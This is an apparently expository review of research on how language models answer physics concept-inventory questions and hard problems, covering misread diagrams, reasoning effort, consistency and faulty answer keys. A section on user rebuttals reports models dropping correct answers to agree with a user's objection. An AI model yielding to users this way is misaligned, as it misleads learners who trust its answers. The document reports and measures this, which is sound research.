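- Failing to apply a law to the arrangement in the picture, the most common type, in 60% of responses to the 11 items where it occurred. GPT-4o often confused left with right, or into the page with out of it.

Polverini and colleagues call the last type a difficulty with spatial coordination. Tufino and colleagues would count most such mistakes as reasoning errors, because they use "coordination" only for an answer letter that does not follow from the text. The shares in the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

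The right-hand rule produced the clearest examples. The rule gives the direction of the force that a magnetic field exerts on a moving charge, which is at right angles to both the field and the charge's motion. In one version, the fingers of the right hand point along the motion of a positive charge, the palm faces in the direction of the field, and the thumb shows the force. GPT-4o stated some version of the rule in 79% of its responses to the four items on this force. Of those statements, 95% were correct, but GPT-4o then misapplied the rule in 70% of the correct cases, so it both stated and applied the rule correctly in fewer than a quarter of its responses to these items. Some responses described an anatomically impossible hand, or a left hand instead of a right one.

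The hand rule also changed between repeats of the same item. Sometimes the fingers stood for the motion and the thumb for the force. At other times the thumb stood for the motion, the fingers for the field and the palm for the force. Both versions are valid, so the change would not show up in a success rate or an entropy. But a student who asked twice could easily mix them up, which can give the wrong direction.

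### A test that was not online

All these tests had been on the internet for years, so the models' training data may have included the questions and perhaps the answer keys. Using the unpublished relative-motion inventory largely removes this problem. Between 20 December 2025 and 10 January 2026, Tufino and colleagues gave three models screenshots of its 21 questions, submitting each question 30 times per model, and collected 1,890 responses.

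Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%. The 267 first-year physics students, who had taken the test in Italian after a course on the subject, averaged 62%. The scores don't rank the models fairly because only the Gemini models ran with extended reasoning on, which is Google's default. GPT-5.2 ran with it off because OpenAI does not let users set the temperature while it is on. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 reached about 85%. The two Gemini models can be compared more fairly, and the lighter, cheaper Flash equalled or beat Pro on every item.

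All three models were right nearly every time on 11 of the 21 items. Most of their errors were on a few of the others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the items the models most often got wrong, with GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Item | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | GPT-5.2, high | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone crossing a river | 93 | 40 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 84 |
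| Pendulum in free fall | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| Orbital motion | 100 | 100 | 43 | 97 | 93 | 81 |
| A body in its own frame (reworded) | 100 | 100 | 80 | 97 | 93 | 87 |
| Water, frictionless slope | 100 | 100 | 7 | 60 | 90 | 21 |
| Water, rough slope | 57 | 33 | 3 | 23 | 13 | 39 |
| Item 20 | 93 | 13 | 10 | 63 | 50 | 53 |
| All 21 items | 97 | 89 | 73 | 85 | 86 | 62 |

The coders checked every response, right or wrong, for visual, reasoning and coordination errors. Two of them independently coded 180 of GPT-5.2's responses, mostly to difficult items, and agreed on 538 of 540 judgements. One person coded the rest.

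### Misread drawings

Most of the errors came from misreading the picture. This caused all 19 of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers and most of Gemini 3 Pro's. GPT-5.2 made more varied mistakes, but 114 of its 168 wrong answers were on four items (the drone, the two water items and item 20) where it mainly misread the drawing.

The drawing in the drone item uses perspective, so the path straight across the river looks slanted on the page, and GPT-5.2 treated the slant as real. It made the same kind of mistake on a neighbouring item but scored 100%, because the slant there does not affect the answer. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought that GPT-5.2 understood one drawing perfectly and the other not at all.

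Gemini 3 Pro also misread the drone's path in all 18 of its wrong answers. In six of them, it concluded that the drone is slower for the passenger in the boat. In four of those six, it also assumed that boats in physics problems are generally slower than drones, which the problem does not state. Even this assumption would not be enough to support the conclusion. If the drone flew at an angle α to the boat's course, its speed v would look smaller from the boat only if the boat's speed u were less than 2v cos α. A slower boat guarantees this only when α is 60° or less.

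Students found the drone item easy and the pendulum item hard. The pendulum item was easier for the models because they interpreted its drawing correctly, and both Gemini models answered it correctly every time. A teacher who expects a chatbot to be weakest where students are weakest would therefore focus on checking its pendulum answers and could miss errors on the drone item.

### One word in the question

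The first item is about a body as seen from a reference frame that moves with it. In the Italian original, the frame is *solidale al corpo* (fixed to the body), which the English version first translated as "comoving". GPT-5.2 answered correctly in one of 30 runs with that wording, and in 24 after Tufino and colleagues changed "comoving" to "attached". Both Gemini models were right every time with either word.

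In a frame attached to a body, the body's coordinates never change, so its acceleration is zero even if it is speeding up relative to the ground. GPT-5.2 often took "comoving" to mean a frame that matches the body's velocity only for an instant, in which an accelerating body does have an acceleration. Some treatments of special relativity use the word similarly. Many of the 29 wrong answers were therefore reasonable under that interpretation. The six that remained after the rewording are harder to excuse because they confused the acceleration in the body's own frame with the acceleration measured from outside.

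The main results use the reworded item. With the original wording, GPT-5.2's average would have been about 70% instead of 73%. The rewording matters more for the method than for the average, because 30 repeats of the original item gave a very stable result that changing one word could overturn.

### Right answers from wrong explanations

The coders also read the correct responses, and found some false positives, which were correct answers with faulty explanations. GPT-5.2 produced two on an early item, where it first misread the diagram and then described it correctly just before choosing an answer. Its only correct answer on the rough-slope water item was also a false positive, because it gave the water surface an impossible tilt.

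Much more often, a model misdescribed the picture but still chose the right option. On the frictionless-water item, Gemini 3 Flash made a visual error in 23 of its 30 responses and Gemini 3 Pro in 25, yet both answered correctly every time, apparently because the misreading affected only a wrong option. Tufino and colleagues call these answers compensatory and distinguish them from answers with faulty reasoning. A learner who compares the explanation with the drawing will still see that they disagree.

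The reverse was rare. In one item, a passenger on an accelerating train watches an apple fall from a tree. Relative to the train, the apple has a constant downward acceleration and a constant backward one, so if it starts at rest relative to the train, it follows a straight, slanted path. In one run, GPT-5.2 explained why the path is straight, then wrote that the apple is a projectile and so must follow a parabola, and chose the parabola. On this item, the wrong option that the model chose most often was also the most common one among students, 43% of whom chose it.

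### What more reasoning effort repaired

Tufino and colleagues reran the whole test on GPT-5.2 with reasoning effort set to medium and to high. The physics errors mostly disappeared, including those on the pendulum and orbital-motion items, but results on the drone item barely changed. The researchers conclude that extra reasoning removes faulty physics but cannot make up for misreading a picture.

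The frictionless-water item fits this conclusion less well. GPT-5.2's errors there were mainly visual, yet it went from two correct answers to 27 as the reasoning effort increased. For GPT-5.2, the published coding covers only explanations from the runs without reasoning, so it is unclear whether the model read the drawing correctly at high effort or chose the right option despite misreading it, as the Gemini models did.

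Tufino and colleagues also suggest that too much reasoning can do harm, because accuracy fell from 63% at medium effort to 50% at high effort on item 20, and from 23% to 13% on the rough-slope item. These are differences of four and three responses out of 30. The standard error of each difference (the square root of the sum of the two rates' squared standard errors) is 13 points for item 20 and 10 points for the rough-slope item. Each drop is about one standard error, so chance could easily account for both.

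Results from newer models give some support to the broader point that more work does not always help. *PhysMent* (2026), a benchmark of interactive physics problems, limits how many rounds a model gets to experiment and reason. Raising the limit increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 30% to 67%. But GPT-5.5 scored 51% with five rounds and 49% with 15, and Claude Opus 4.7's score stayed roughly the same. However, rounds of experiment differ from reasoning effort on a conceptual question, and the benchmark does not measure whether a model gives the same answer when asked again.

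### Other diagrams and a newer model

Gemini 3 Pro did much better with diagrams in another study from the same winter. For *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 university-level questions that can't be solved without their diagrams. In November and December 2025, they had each model answer every question three times, and they marked the solutions by hand. Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% in mechanics and in electromagnetism, and 96% on Feynman diagrams, which are sketches of particle interactions. One question required it to read a circuit and apply Kirchhoff's laws, the rules for adding up currents and voltages. In an earlier round, older models had invented junctions in this circuit or put resistors on the wrong branches.

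Donaldson and colleagues' conclusion that visual complexity is no longer a fundamental barrier is too broad, because the same model got the drone item wrong in 18 of 30 runs a few weeks later. The kind of drawing may explain the difference. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols, and the reader needs to see which parts connect. The drone drawing requires the reader to recognise a right angle that does not look like one on the page. The samples also differ in size. Three correct solutions out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%, by the same Wilson interval, and there were only five questions per topic.

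The same paper suggests that models still had trouble with the right-hand rule in late 2025. One question asks for the direction of the current induced by a changing magnetic field, and it includes a diagram that the models did not need. Nearly all of the six models from 2024 and early 2025 scored 10 of the 11 marks every time, because they did the calculation correctly but got the direction wrong. The models from late 2025 got the direction right on some attempts and wrong on others, so their average score was higher than that of the earlier models but their answers were less consistent.

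Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, less than four months after releasing it, so nobody can repeat the drone test on that model. Tufino and colleagues ran their inventory on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, again asking each item 30 times. Correct answers rose from 4 to 30 on item 20 and from 10 to 16 on the rough-slope item, but fell from 12 to 5 on the drone item. The average rose from 88% to 93%, excluding the orbital-motion item, which has two acceptable answers and was scored more strictly in the rerun.

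These changes cannot be attributed to the newer model alone, because the temperature also rose from 0.7 to 1.0 and the reasoning setting changed from high to medium. Temperature may matter a lot on a single item. When Tufino and colleagues raised it for Gemini 3 Flash and changed nothing else, the model's overall average barely moved, but its correct answers on the rough-slope item fell from 17 out of 30 to 7.

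## Different questions about the same physics

Repeating a question shows how stable a model's answer to that question is. Researchers have to change the question and keep the principle to find out whether a model applies the principle consistently. An average score does not measure this. Suppose a test consists of many sets of four questions, with one principle behind each set, and a model gets 90% of the questions right. If its errors are random, it gets all four questions right in about 66% (0.9⁴) of the sets. If it gets every question wrong in some sets and every question right in the rest, the figure is 90%. If no set contains more than one error, the figure is 60%. In the second case the model is missing one principle in ten, while in the other two it applies many principles in some questions and not in others.

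### Matched questions

*Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (Wu and Ismaili, 2026) calls two problems isomorphic if they require the same core concepts or principles. It notes that this is an expert's view, and that novices may not see the problems as alike. One such pair, used by diSessa and colleagues, is the ball whirling on a string and the ball running round inside a tube. *IsoSci* (2026), a benchmark of paired problems from different sciences, uses "isomorphic" differently, for two problems that share a reasoning procedure but need no common subject knowledge.

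Matched questions are hard to write. Wu and Ismaili built a system of language-model agents to rewrite 13 multiple-choice questions from a mechanics course, and checked the 247 new questions it produced. The physics stayed the same in 95% of them, but only 59% kept the logic of the distractors (the wrong answer choices), and 89% were solvable as written. The task in one question was to find the length of a vector with components 4 and 7, which is √65, or about 8.06. The system treated "8" as wrong and "none of the above" as right. If 11% of questions are faulty and the faults occur at random, only 63% of sets of four contain no faulty question. Somebody therefore has to check the questions before attributing inconsistent answers to a model.

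In *Whither A.I. tutors in physics?*, Reid and Galloway rewrote five text-only questions from the Force Concept Inventory with new contexts to test whether ChatGPT does well because it has already seen the inventory. On the original 30 questions, asked ten times each, GPT-4o scored 69% and ChatGPT-5.2 scored 86%. They conclude that ChatGPT is now almost flawless on basic introductory physics, but that its stated confidence is a poor indicator of whether its answer is correct. It sometimes reported 99% confidence on a question it never got right.

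Strong models' scores vary little across ordinary sets of matched problems. In *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (2026), larger models came close to full marks on banks of isomorphic problems, while very small models got hardly any right. Scores near either extreme make it hard to detect differences between versions of a problem. Other researchers have looked for inconsistency by changing the task or the laws of physics.

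### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) compared how well models define a concept with how well they use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme. They named the pattern after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

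"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. One interpretation, *f\**, is correct. The paper assumes that people misunderstand concepts in only a few, orderly ways. For example, someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, that a person will answer all correctly only if they hold *f\**. A model has potemkin understanding if it passes the keystone but its *f* differs from *f\**. Concept inventories depend on the same assumption about people, which may not hold for models.

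Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use each concept in three ways:

- Classification: judge whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
- Generation: write an instance that meets certain constraints.
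- Editing: change an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. For classification, where guessing gives 50%, the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 means no better than chance. The overall classification rate of 0.55 means the models got about 28% of the examples wrong. The rates for generation and editing, both 0.40, were not doubled, so the models did worse on these tasks than on classification, even though the published rates are lower.

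A separate test measured whether a model contradicts itself. The model wrote an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then judged in a new query whether its own text was an instance. The incoherence score is the share of mismatches, again doubled. This score comes closer to measuring consistency because it does not depend on a correct answer.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing | Incoherence |
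|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 0.16 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 0.03 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

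Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models hold conflicting notions of the same idea. The table supports this for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which disagreed with their own examples about 30% of the time. The other seven models had an average incoherence score of 0.11, or about one mismatch in 18. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, almost never contradicted itself but failed about half of the editing tasks. It seems to have been consistent but wrong, although a model can also get a low incoherence score by writing easy examples.

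In a third procedure, each model wrote new questions related to a benchmark question it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers for itself to grade. The scaled rate of disagreement was 0.62. The researchers call this a lower bound on potemkins because a disagreement means that either the answer or the grade was wrong, but that argument applies to the unscaled rate, 31%. Some of those disagreements may come from deliberate mistakes too slight to notice.

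The main objection is to the comparison with people. Because the models defined nearly every concept correctly, the potemkin rate is almost the same as their ordinary error rate on the three tasks. The errors are striking only if people who can define a concept can also use it. The researchers support this assumption with examples of mistakes that people would not make, but they report no human scores. The assumption is doubtful in physics, where teachers use concept inventories partly because students who can recite Newton's third law still say that a truck pushes harder on a car than the car pushes back. Mancoridis and colleagues did try a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but it made later success only modestly more likely.

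Some tasks also tested more than the concept. One generation task required a 3 × 3 game with a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player can gain without another losing), and sometimes also required that no number appear twice. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake. For the biases, the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists about a Reddit post, which is less certain than the syllable count of a haiku. None of the 32 concepts came from physics, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

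### Physics with different laws

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, ran a related test on newer models. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out the laws of three worlds that differ from ours:

- In the F = mv world, force determines speed instead of acceleration. A pushed block moves at full speed at once and stops the instant the push ends.
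- In the Aristotelian world, heavier bodies fall faster, a cart stops soon after its pusher lets go, and the stars follow rules of their own.
- In Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second, with no friction or other cause.

Each trial had four stages. The model read 10 or 12 observations in everyday language and proposed rules to explain them, without using banned words such as "inertia". It then restated the rules so that someone else could apply them, predicted what would happen in new situations, and reviewed its work for errors. Every stage took place in a new session, where the model saw only the text it had produced earlier. Two language models graded the results, and a human audit settled their disagreements.

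Zhang ran five trials per model in each world, 45 in all. A trial passed only if the rules, the restatement and every prediction were right. In the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds, the rules also had to be well organised. Six of 15 trials passed in each of those two worlds, and none passed in Decay World.

Decay World tests consistency across items most directly, because one rule covers a spring, a cooling cup, a spinning top and an orbiting marble. In eight trials the model failed to find the rules, most often because it did not identify that all four decay at the same rate, even when it could describe each decay separately.

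The predictions went wrong in a similar way. All 60 quantitative predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. The typical mistake was to assume that energy was the quantity that decayed, and to calculate everything else from it. For example, a spring that starts with an amplitude of 10 cm should have 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7 cm, left after 100 seconds. In ordinary physics, its energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude. If the energy lost 1% per second, the amplitude would shrink by a factor of only √0.99 each second, leaving about 6 cm. A cup's thermal energy is roughly proportional to its temperature, so the cup would still cool at the full 1% per second, and the spring and the cup would no longer share a single rate.

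Nearly everything in Decay World shrinks, so getting every direction right there is less impressive than it sounds. In the F = mv world, the models made no errors of this type in 45 predictions, but they had more trouble finding the rule, and Gemini reverted to F = ma in four of its five trials. The models caught few mistakes in their final reviews. They reported no error in 22 of the 30 trials that had one in the first three stages.

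The sample is too small to rank the models. GPT-5.5 passed four Aristotelian trials and Claude two, but even a model that fails all five trials could have a true pass rate as high as 43%, by the Wilson interval. The pass mark was also strict. GPT-5.5 had the physics right in all five F = mv trials but failed three because its rules were untidy or redundant. Gemini's predictions were right in three of the four trials where its rules failed, so either it did not follow its own rules or the graders judged those rules harshly. Where the two graders disagreed, the audit mostly upheld the GPT grader's verdicts on the Aristotelian world and the Claude grader's on F = mv.

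### Changing a word in the problem

Wording can also change which physics a model uses. Dunlap, Sissons and Widenhorn (2025), in *Descending an inclined plane with a large language model*, gave GPT-4 many versions of a problem about an object released on a slope, varying the object, the verb and the description of the slope. The wording determines whether the object should slide or roll. Without friction, a sliding object turns all its potential energy into forward motion, so its speed after a drop *h* is √(2gh). A rolling object also spins, which takes some of the energy, so its speed is √(2gh/(1 + β)), where β is 2/5 for a solid sphere and 2/3 for a thin hollow one. After a drop of 1 m, the sliding object moves at 4.4 m/s, the solid sphere at 3.7 m/s and the hollow sphere at 3.4 m/s.

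An earlier report on the same work, *Analyzing the responses of GPT-4 to permutations of a standard mechanics problem* by Widenhorn, Sissons and Dunlap (2024), found that GPT-4 treated a "solid sphere" as rolling much more often than a "basketball", possibly because textbook problems about rolling use the term "solid sphere". A basketball also rolls down a ramp. Nearly half of GPT-4's responses agreed with those of experts. Twenty introductory students were also inconsistent, but in different places. Even when GPT-4 was right, it generally left out assumptions that its answer needed, and it rarely identified contradictions in a description.

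A later study, *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn, 2026), asked newer OpenAI models for the speed of a basketball released on a 1 m wooden ramp, 40 times each, with the three speeds above as options. With minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 treated the ball as a solid sphere in 35 runs and as a hollow one in one. At medium and high effort, it chose the hollow sphere every time. GPT-5-mini treated the ball as sliding in all 40 runs at minimal effort and as a rolling hollow ball in all 40 at high effort. More reasoning seems to have fixed this problem, although the options also helped, since a choice of three speeds suggests that the ball could move in more than one way.

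Extra information can make explanations worse while barely changing accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Qualitative Reasoning Tasks* (AlGhamdi, Nuamah and Bundy, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 2,694 two-choice questions about everyday science, with and without notes on the relevant cause and effect. With the notes, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 83.6%. But in a random sample of 800 questions, the number of explanations that stated the right concept and drew the wrong conclusion rose from 26 to 65 for GPT-4 and from 43 to 71 for GPT-3.5.

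In one such case, the model had to choose whether 500 or 1,500 feet would be the easier test of a submarine's resistance to pressure. It explained that pressure rises with depth and that 1,500 feet would be the more rigorous test, then chose 1,500 feet. Its physics was right, but its answer ignored the word "easier". In another case, the model reasoned correctly that removing resistors from a series circuit lowers the total resistance, then wrote that the notes seemed to point to an increase. AlGhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting of the explanations was partly subjective. One word changed most of GPT-5.2's answers to the question about a "comoving" frame, which shows that wording can also affect newer models.

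Some changes to a prompt have little effect on how a model solves a problem. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025), GPT-5 Thinking solved a standard lift problem symbolically, showed that *g* cancels, and checked the result. When asked to act like an undergraduate, it used a more casual tone but almost the same method.

### The same test in 35 languages

Translating a question changes its wording but not its physics. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o screenshots of 54 concept inventories, covering 35 languages in total, and submitted each screenshot three times. GPT-4o averaged 71% in English, which was its best language for 27 of the 36 inventories that also existed in another language.

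On the Force Concept Inventory, GPT-4o scored 74% in Portuguese and Polish, 69% in English, 22% in Tamil and 20% in Punjabi. Each question has five options, so guessing would give 20%. Each score is based on 90 responses, which gives a standard error of about five percentage points, and probably more because repeated answers to the same question tend to agree. The five-point lead of Portuguese and Polish over English is therefore not good evidence of an advantage, but the gap between Polish and Punjabi is far too large to be chance.

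The difference in scores between languages may still have little to do with physics. GPT-4o had to read each question from a picture, so it may have misread the Punjabi or Tamil script. Submitting the same questions as typed text would help to distinguish reading errors from reasoning errors. Kortemeyer and colleagues also could not judge the quality of most of the translations. They found that the questions GPT-4o tended to get wrong in one language were largely the ones it tended to get wrong in others, which suggests that the language mostly raised or lowered its scores without changing which ideas it had difficulty with.

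The scores also varied with the form of the questions, even between tests of the same subject. GPT-4o scored between 78% and 86% on the Quantum Mechanics Conceptual Survey, depending on the language. It scored 32% on the English version of the Quantum Mechanics Visualization Instrument, which covers several of the same topics but relies heavily on graphs of wave functions.

### When a user disputes the answer

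GPT-3.5 changed its answer about momentum several times under questioning, but a single conversation cannot show how often models change their answers when challenged. Dunlap and colleagues measured this in their study of rebuttals, using the basketball problem and a modified version of the question about a steel ball whose string breaks. They wrote a short argument for every option, then placed one in the chat history as if the model had given it, had the user object with another, and asked the model to choose again. They tested every pair of options ten times on each of 17 OpenAI model settings.

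Agreeing with an objection is a fault only if the objection is wrong, so the researchers also swapped the two arguments. For each pair of options, they calculated how often the model sided with the user before and after the swap, and used the smaller share as the score. The score is zero for a model that always picks the better option, since it sides with the user in only one arrangement, and one for a model that always agrees with the user.

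GPT-4.1 scored 1 on the choice between a hollow and a solid ball, because it accepted whichever answer the user argued for. It scored 0 on the choice between a rolling solid ball and a sliding one, because it never switched from rolling to sliding. A single score for how readily a model agrees with users would hide this difference. When the planted answer was the hollow ball, which was the best answer, GPT-4.1 abandoned it in 13 of 20 runs and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano abandoned it in 19. GPT-5-mini never did, and GPT-5 did at most once.

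The smaller models did much worse on the string problem, which depends on a drawing. GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano agreed with the user every time, whether the user was right or wrong. GPT-5-mini gave up a correct answer in at least 80% of runs at every reasoning effort except the lowest. The table shows GPT-5's results, with each count out of 40.

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Right when first asked | Accepted a correct objection | Gave up a correct answer |
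|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Low | 21 | 28 | 15 |
| Medium | 32 | 36 | 9 |
| High | 31 | 40 | 3 |

At minimal effort, GPT-5 rarely changed its answer when challenged, whether the answer was right or wrong. At high effort, it kept the correct answer just as often and accepted every correct objection. A chatbot tutor should keep a correct answer when a learner wrongly disputes it and change a wrong one when the learner spots the mistake. On this problem, GPT-5 did both reliably only at high effort.

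An objection can also improve an answer. At minimal effort, GPT-5 chose the hollow ball in only 1 of 40 runs when first asked about the ramp, but in 43 of 60 runs after it had read two competing arguments. It could recognise the better argument without being able to produce it. The researchers wrote out a reasoned case for each option, whereas a real student may write only "I think you're wrong", which gives the model no argument to evaluate. The researchers also planted answers that the model might never have given. The results show that a model's response to an objection depends on the question, but with two problems and one company's models, they don't show how often students would meet each kind of response.

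## Expert grading of worked solutions to hard problems

Strong models now answer most concept-inventory questions correctly, and many of their remaining errors come from misread drawings, so these questions yield few faulty explanations to study. Harder problems yield more because a long solution gives a model many chances to write something false. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, used such problems and labelled the working separately from the answer.

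The problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be difficult for AI models. Questions with pictures, multiple-choice questions and questions that only test recall were left out, and some badly posed questions were dropped later. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution, in numbered steps, to each of the remaining 79 problems. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had the right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but an error in the reasoning. So about 16% of the 154 correct answers came with flawed reasoning.

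In West's 2023 grading of GPT-3.5, the share was one in three, on far easier questions. A 16% rate is also compatible with very accurate individual steps. If each step independently has a 1.7% chance of containing a false claim, about 16% of ten-step solutions will contain at least one.

### The first false step

The labellers looked for the earliest numbered step containing a false claim about the problem, physics, mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. They counted a false claim even if the model later corrected it or nothing depended on it. They did not count leaving out a derivation, or trying an approach and giving it up, as long as the attempt contained no false claim.

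Suppose a problem says that a body falls from a height R. The solution uses 2R in step 2, then makes a separate mistake in step 7 that determines the final number. Under a rule that graders mark the first false step, they would mark step 2. They don't have to judge which error caused the wrong answer, which is harder to agree on than which false step came first.

Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, two language models labelled all 237 through a debate in which Claude Opus 4.8 proposed labels, GPT-5.5 criticized them, and Claude decided the final labels after seeing GPT-5.5's own. The lead author then combined the two sets and settled disagreements without seeing which set each label came from.

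Where both sets covered a solution, they agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of cases and on whether the solution contained an error in 79.3%. Since 45% of the solutions ended up marked as containing an error, two labellers who each flagged that share at random would agree about half the time. When both sets had a faulty step marked, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, against about 15% for random choices.

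Agreement between human annotators was not much better. In a trial run, six annotators independently marked 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. They disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning. The researchers also asked them to rate each solution's coherence, but dropped the question because 92% of the ratings were the same.

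The labels on the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers are the least certain. The lead author settled 16 of them, compared with 26 of the other 213. The people and models who made the final labels also had the correct answer, which may have led them to miss small errors in solutions that reached it. The true share could be higher or lower than 16%.

### Errors that left the answer intact

Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 errors by the part they played in the solution:

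- Eight belonged to a line of reasoning that the model abandoned, or the model corrected them before the end. One solution stated that a matrix had rank one, then calculated several steps later that its rank was d.
- Seven were side claims. In a problem about a wave crossing a slab of material that changes with time, a model treated the transmitted wave as having a single fixed wavelength. The boundary fixes the frequency instead. The question asked only for the amplitude, which was right.
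- Seven were slips in numbers or algebra that did not change the result. One model put the same wrong factor, equal to +1 or −1, into two places, where it cancelled.
- In the remaining two, the argument for the answer failed.

One of those two concerned a violin with a mute on its bridge. The question asked which group of parameters in a model of the violin the mute changes, and whether the last parameter in the group goes up or down. That parameter was a resonance frequency. The language model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that an amplitude decreases. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass, just as a heavier weight on a spring bounces more slowly.

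The other question, from a theory with extra dimensions, was to count certain eigenvalues (the values an equation allows) below 14. The model wrongly treated every non-zero eigenvalue as occurring exactly twice. The two eigenvalues it took to be equal are actually about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so its count was still correct.

If only these two count as false positives, the rate is two in 154, or about 1%, with a Wilson interval that runs up to about 5%. The 16% figure counts every correct answer whose solution includes a false claim. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone who only needs the result. A student who reads each line to learn from it faces a risk closer to the higher figure, because nothing in the text shows that a side claim is unimportant. The eight abandoned or corrected errors are less harmful if the student reads to the end and notices the correction.

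### Wrong answer keys

Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 questions closely and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer, which they corrected before labelling the solutions. Most benchmarks lack this safeguard and mark only the final answer. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of Olympiad-level problems, prompts models for a full derivation, but its three language-model judges check only whether the final answer is correct. Automatic graders that have the reference answer tend to judge the conclusion more than the argument, so a wrong reference answer can mislead them even when they read the whole solution.

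In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), a team led from Yale University, re-examined six physics benchmarks, using only text questions with a definite answer. From four of the benchmarks, they collected the 250 questions for which the original grader had rejected every answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which had made one to five attempts at each. Physics PhD students then read the question, the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI model, and decided where the fault lay.

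They blamed the question or its answer key in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and GPT-5.6-Sol in 12. Many grader errors came from programs that compare formulas. One problem was to find the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth. Each ball weighs P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the answer key's P√6/18, but the program gave it no credit.

Some of the wrong keys are easy to recognise. The answer to one question is the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are between pairs of stars. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio cannot be negative, but the key was −√2. The correct value is 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

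Another wrong answer key contains a common misunderstanding of damping. The question asks whether a particle on a spring can ever return to equilibrium sooner with less than critical damping, and the key's answer was no. Critical damping gives the fastest return without overshooting, but a critically damped particle released from rest only approaches equilibrium and never reaches it. With lighter damping, the particle passes through equilibrium after a finite time and overshoots. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly answered yes, and the original grader marked it wrong.

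Two of the reviewers independently judged 196 of the 250 cases and chose the same label in 140, or 71%. A third reviewer settled the other 56. In 22 of those disputes, one of the first two reviewers had blamed the model, while only 12 of the 250 cases were finally attributed to it. Even if all 22 had been the model's fault and none was already among the 12, the total would be 34 cases, or 14%. The AI-written reviews may also have influenced the students. In a related study of exam questions, essays and plots, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) conclude that unreliable human marks limit what any comparison between human and AI markers can show.

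### Scores after re-grading

For the other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists checked questions whether or not a model had failed them, and repaired faulty ones where they could. They found defects in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, and in 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges they had the expertise to check. The official CritPt solutions are not public, so the specialists worked out their own.

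The table shows the average percentage of correct answers before and after correction. The corrected scores are averages over four attempts per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked without tools on every benchmark, while the other two models could use them on the last three.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
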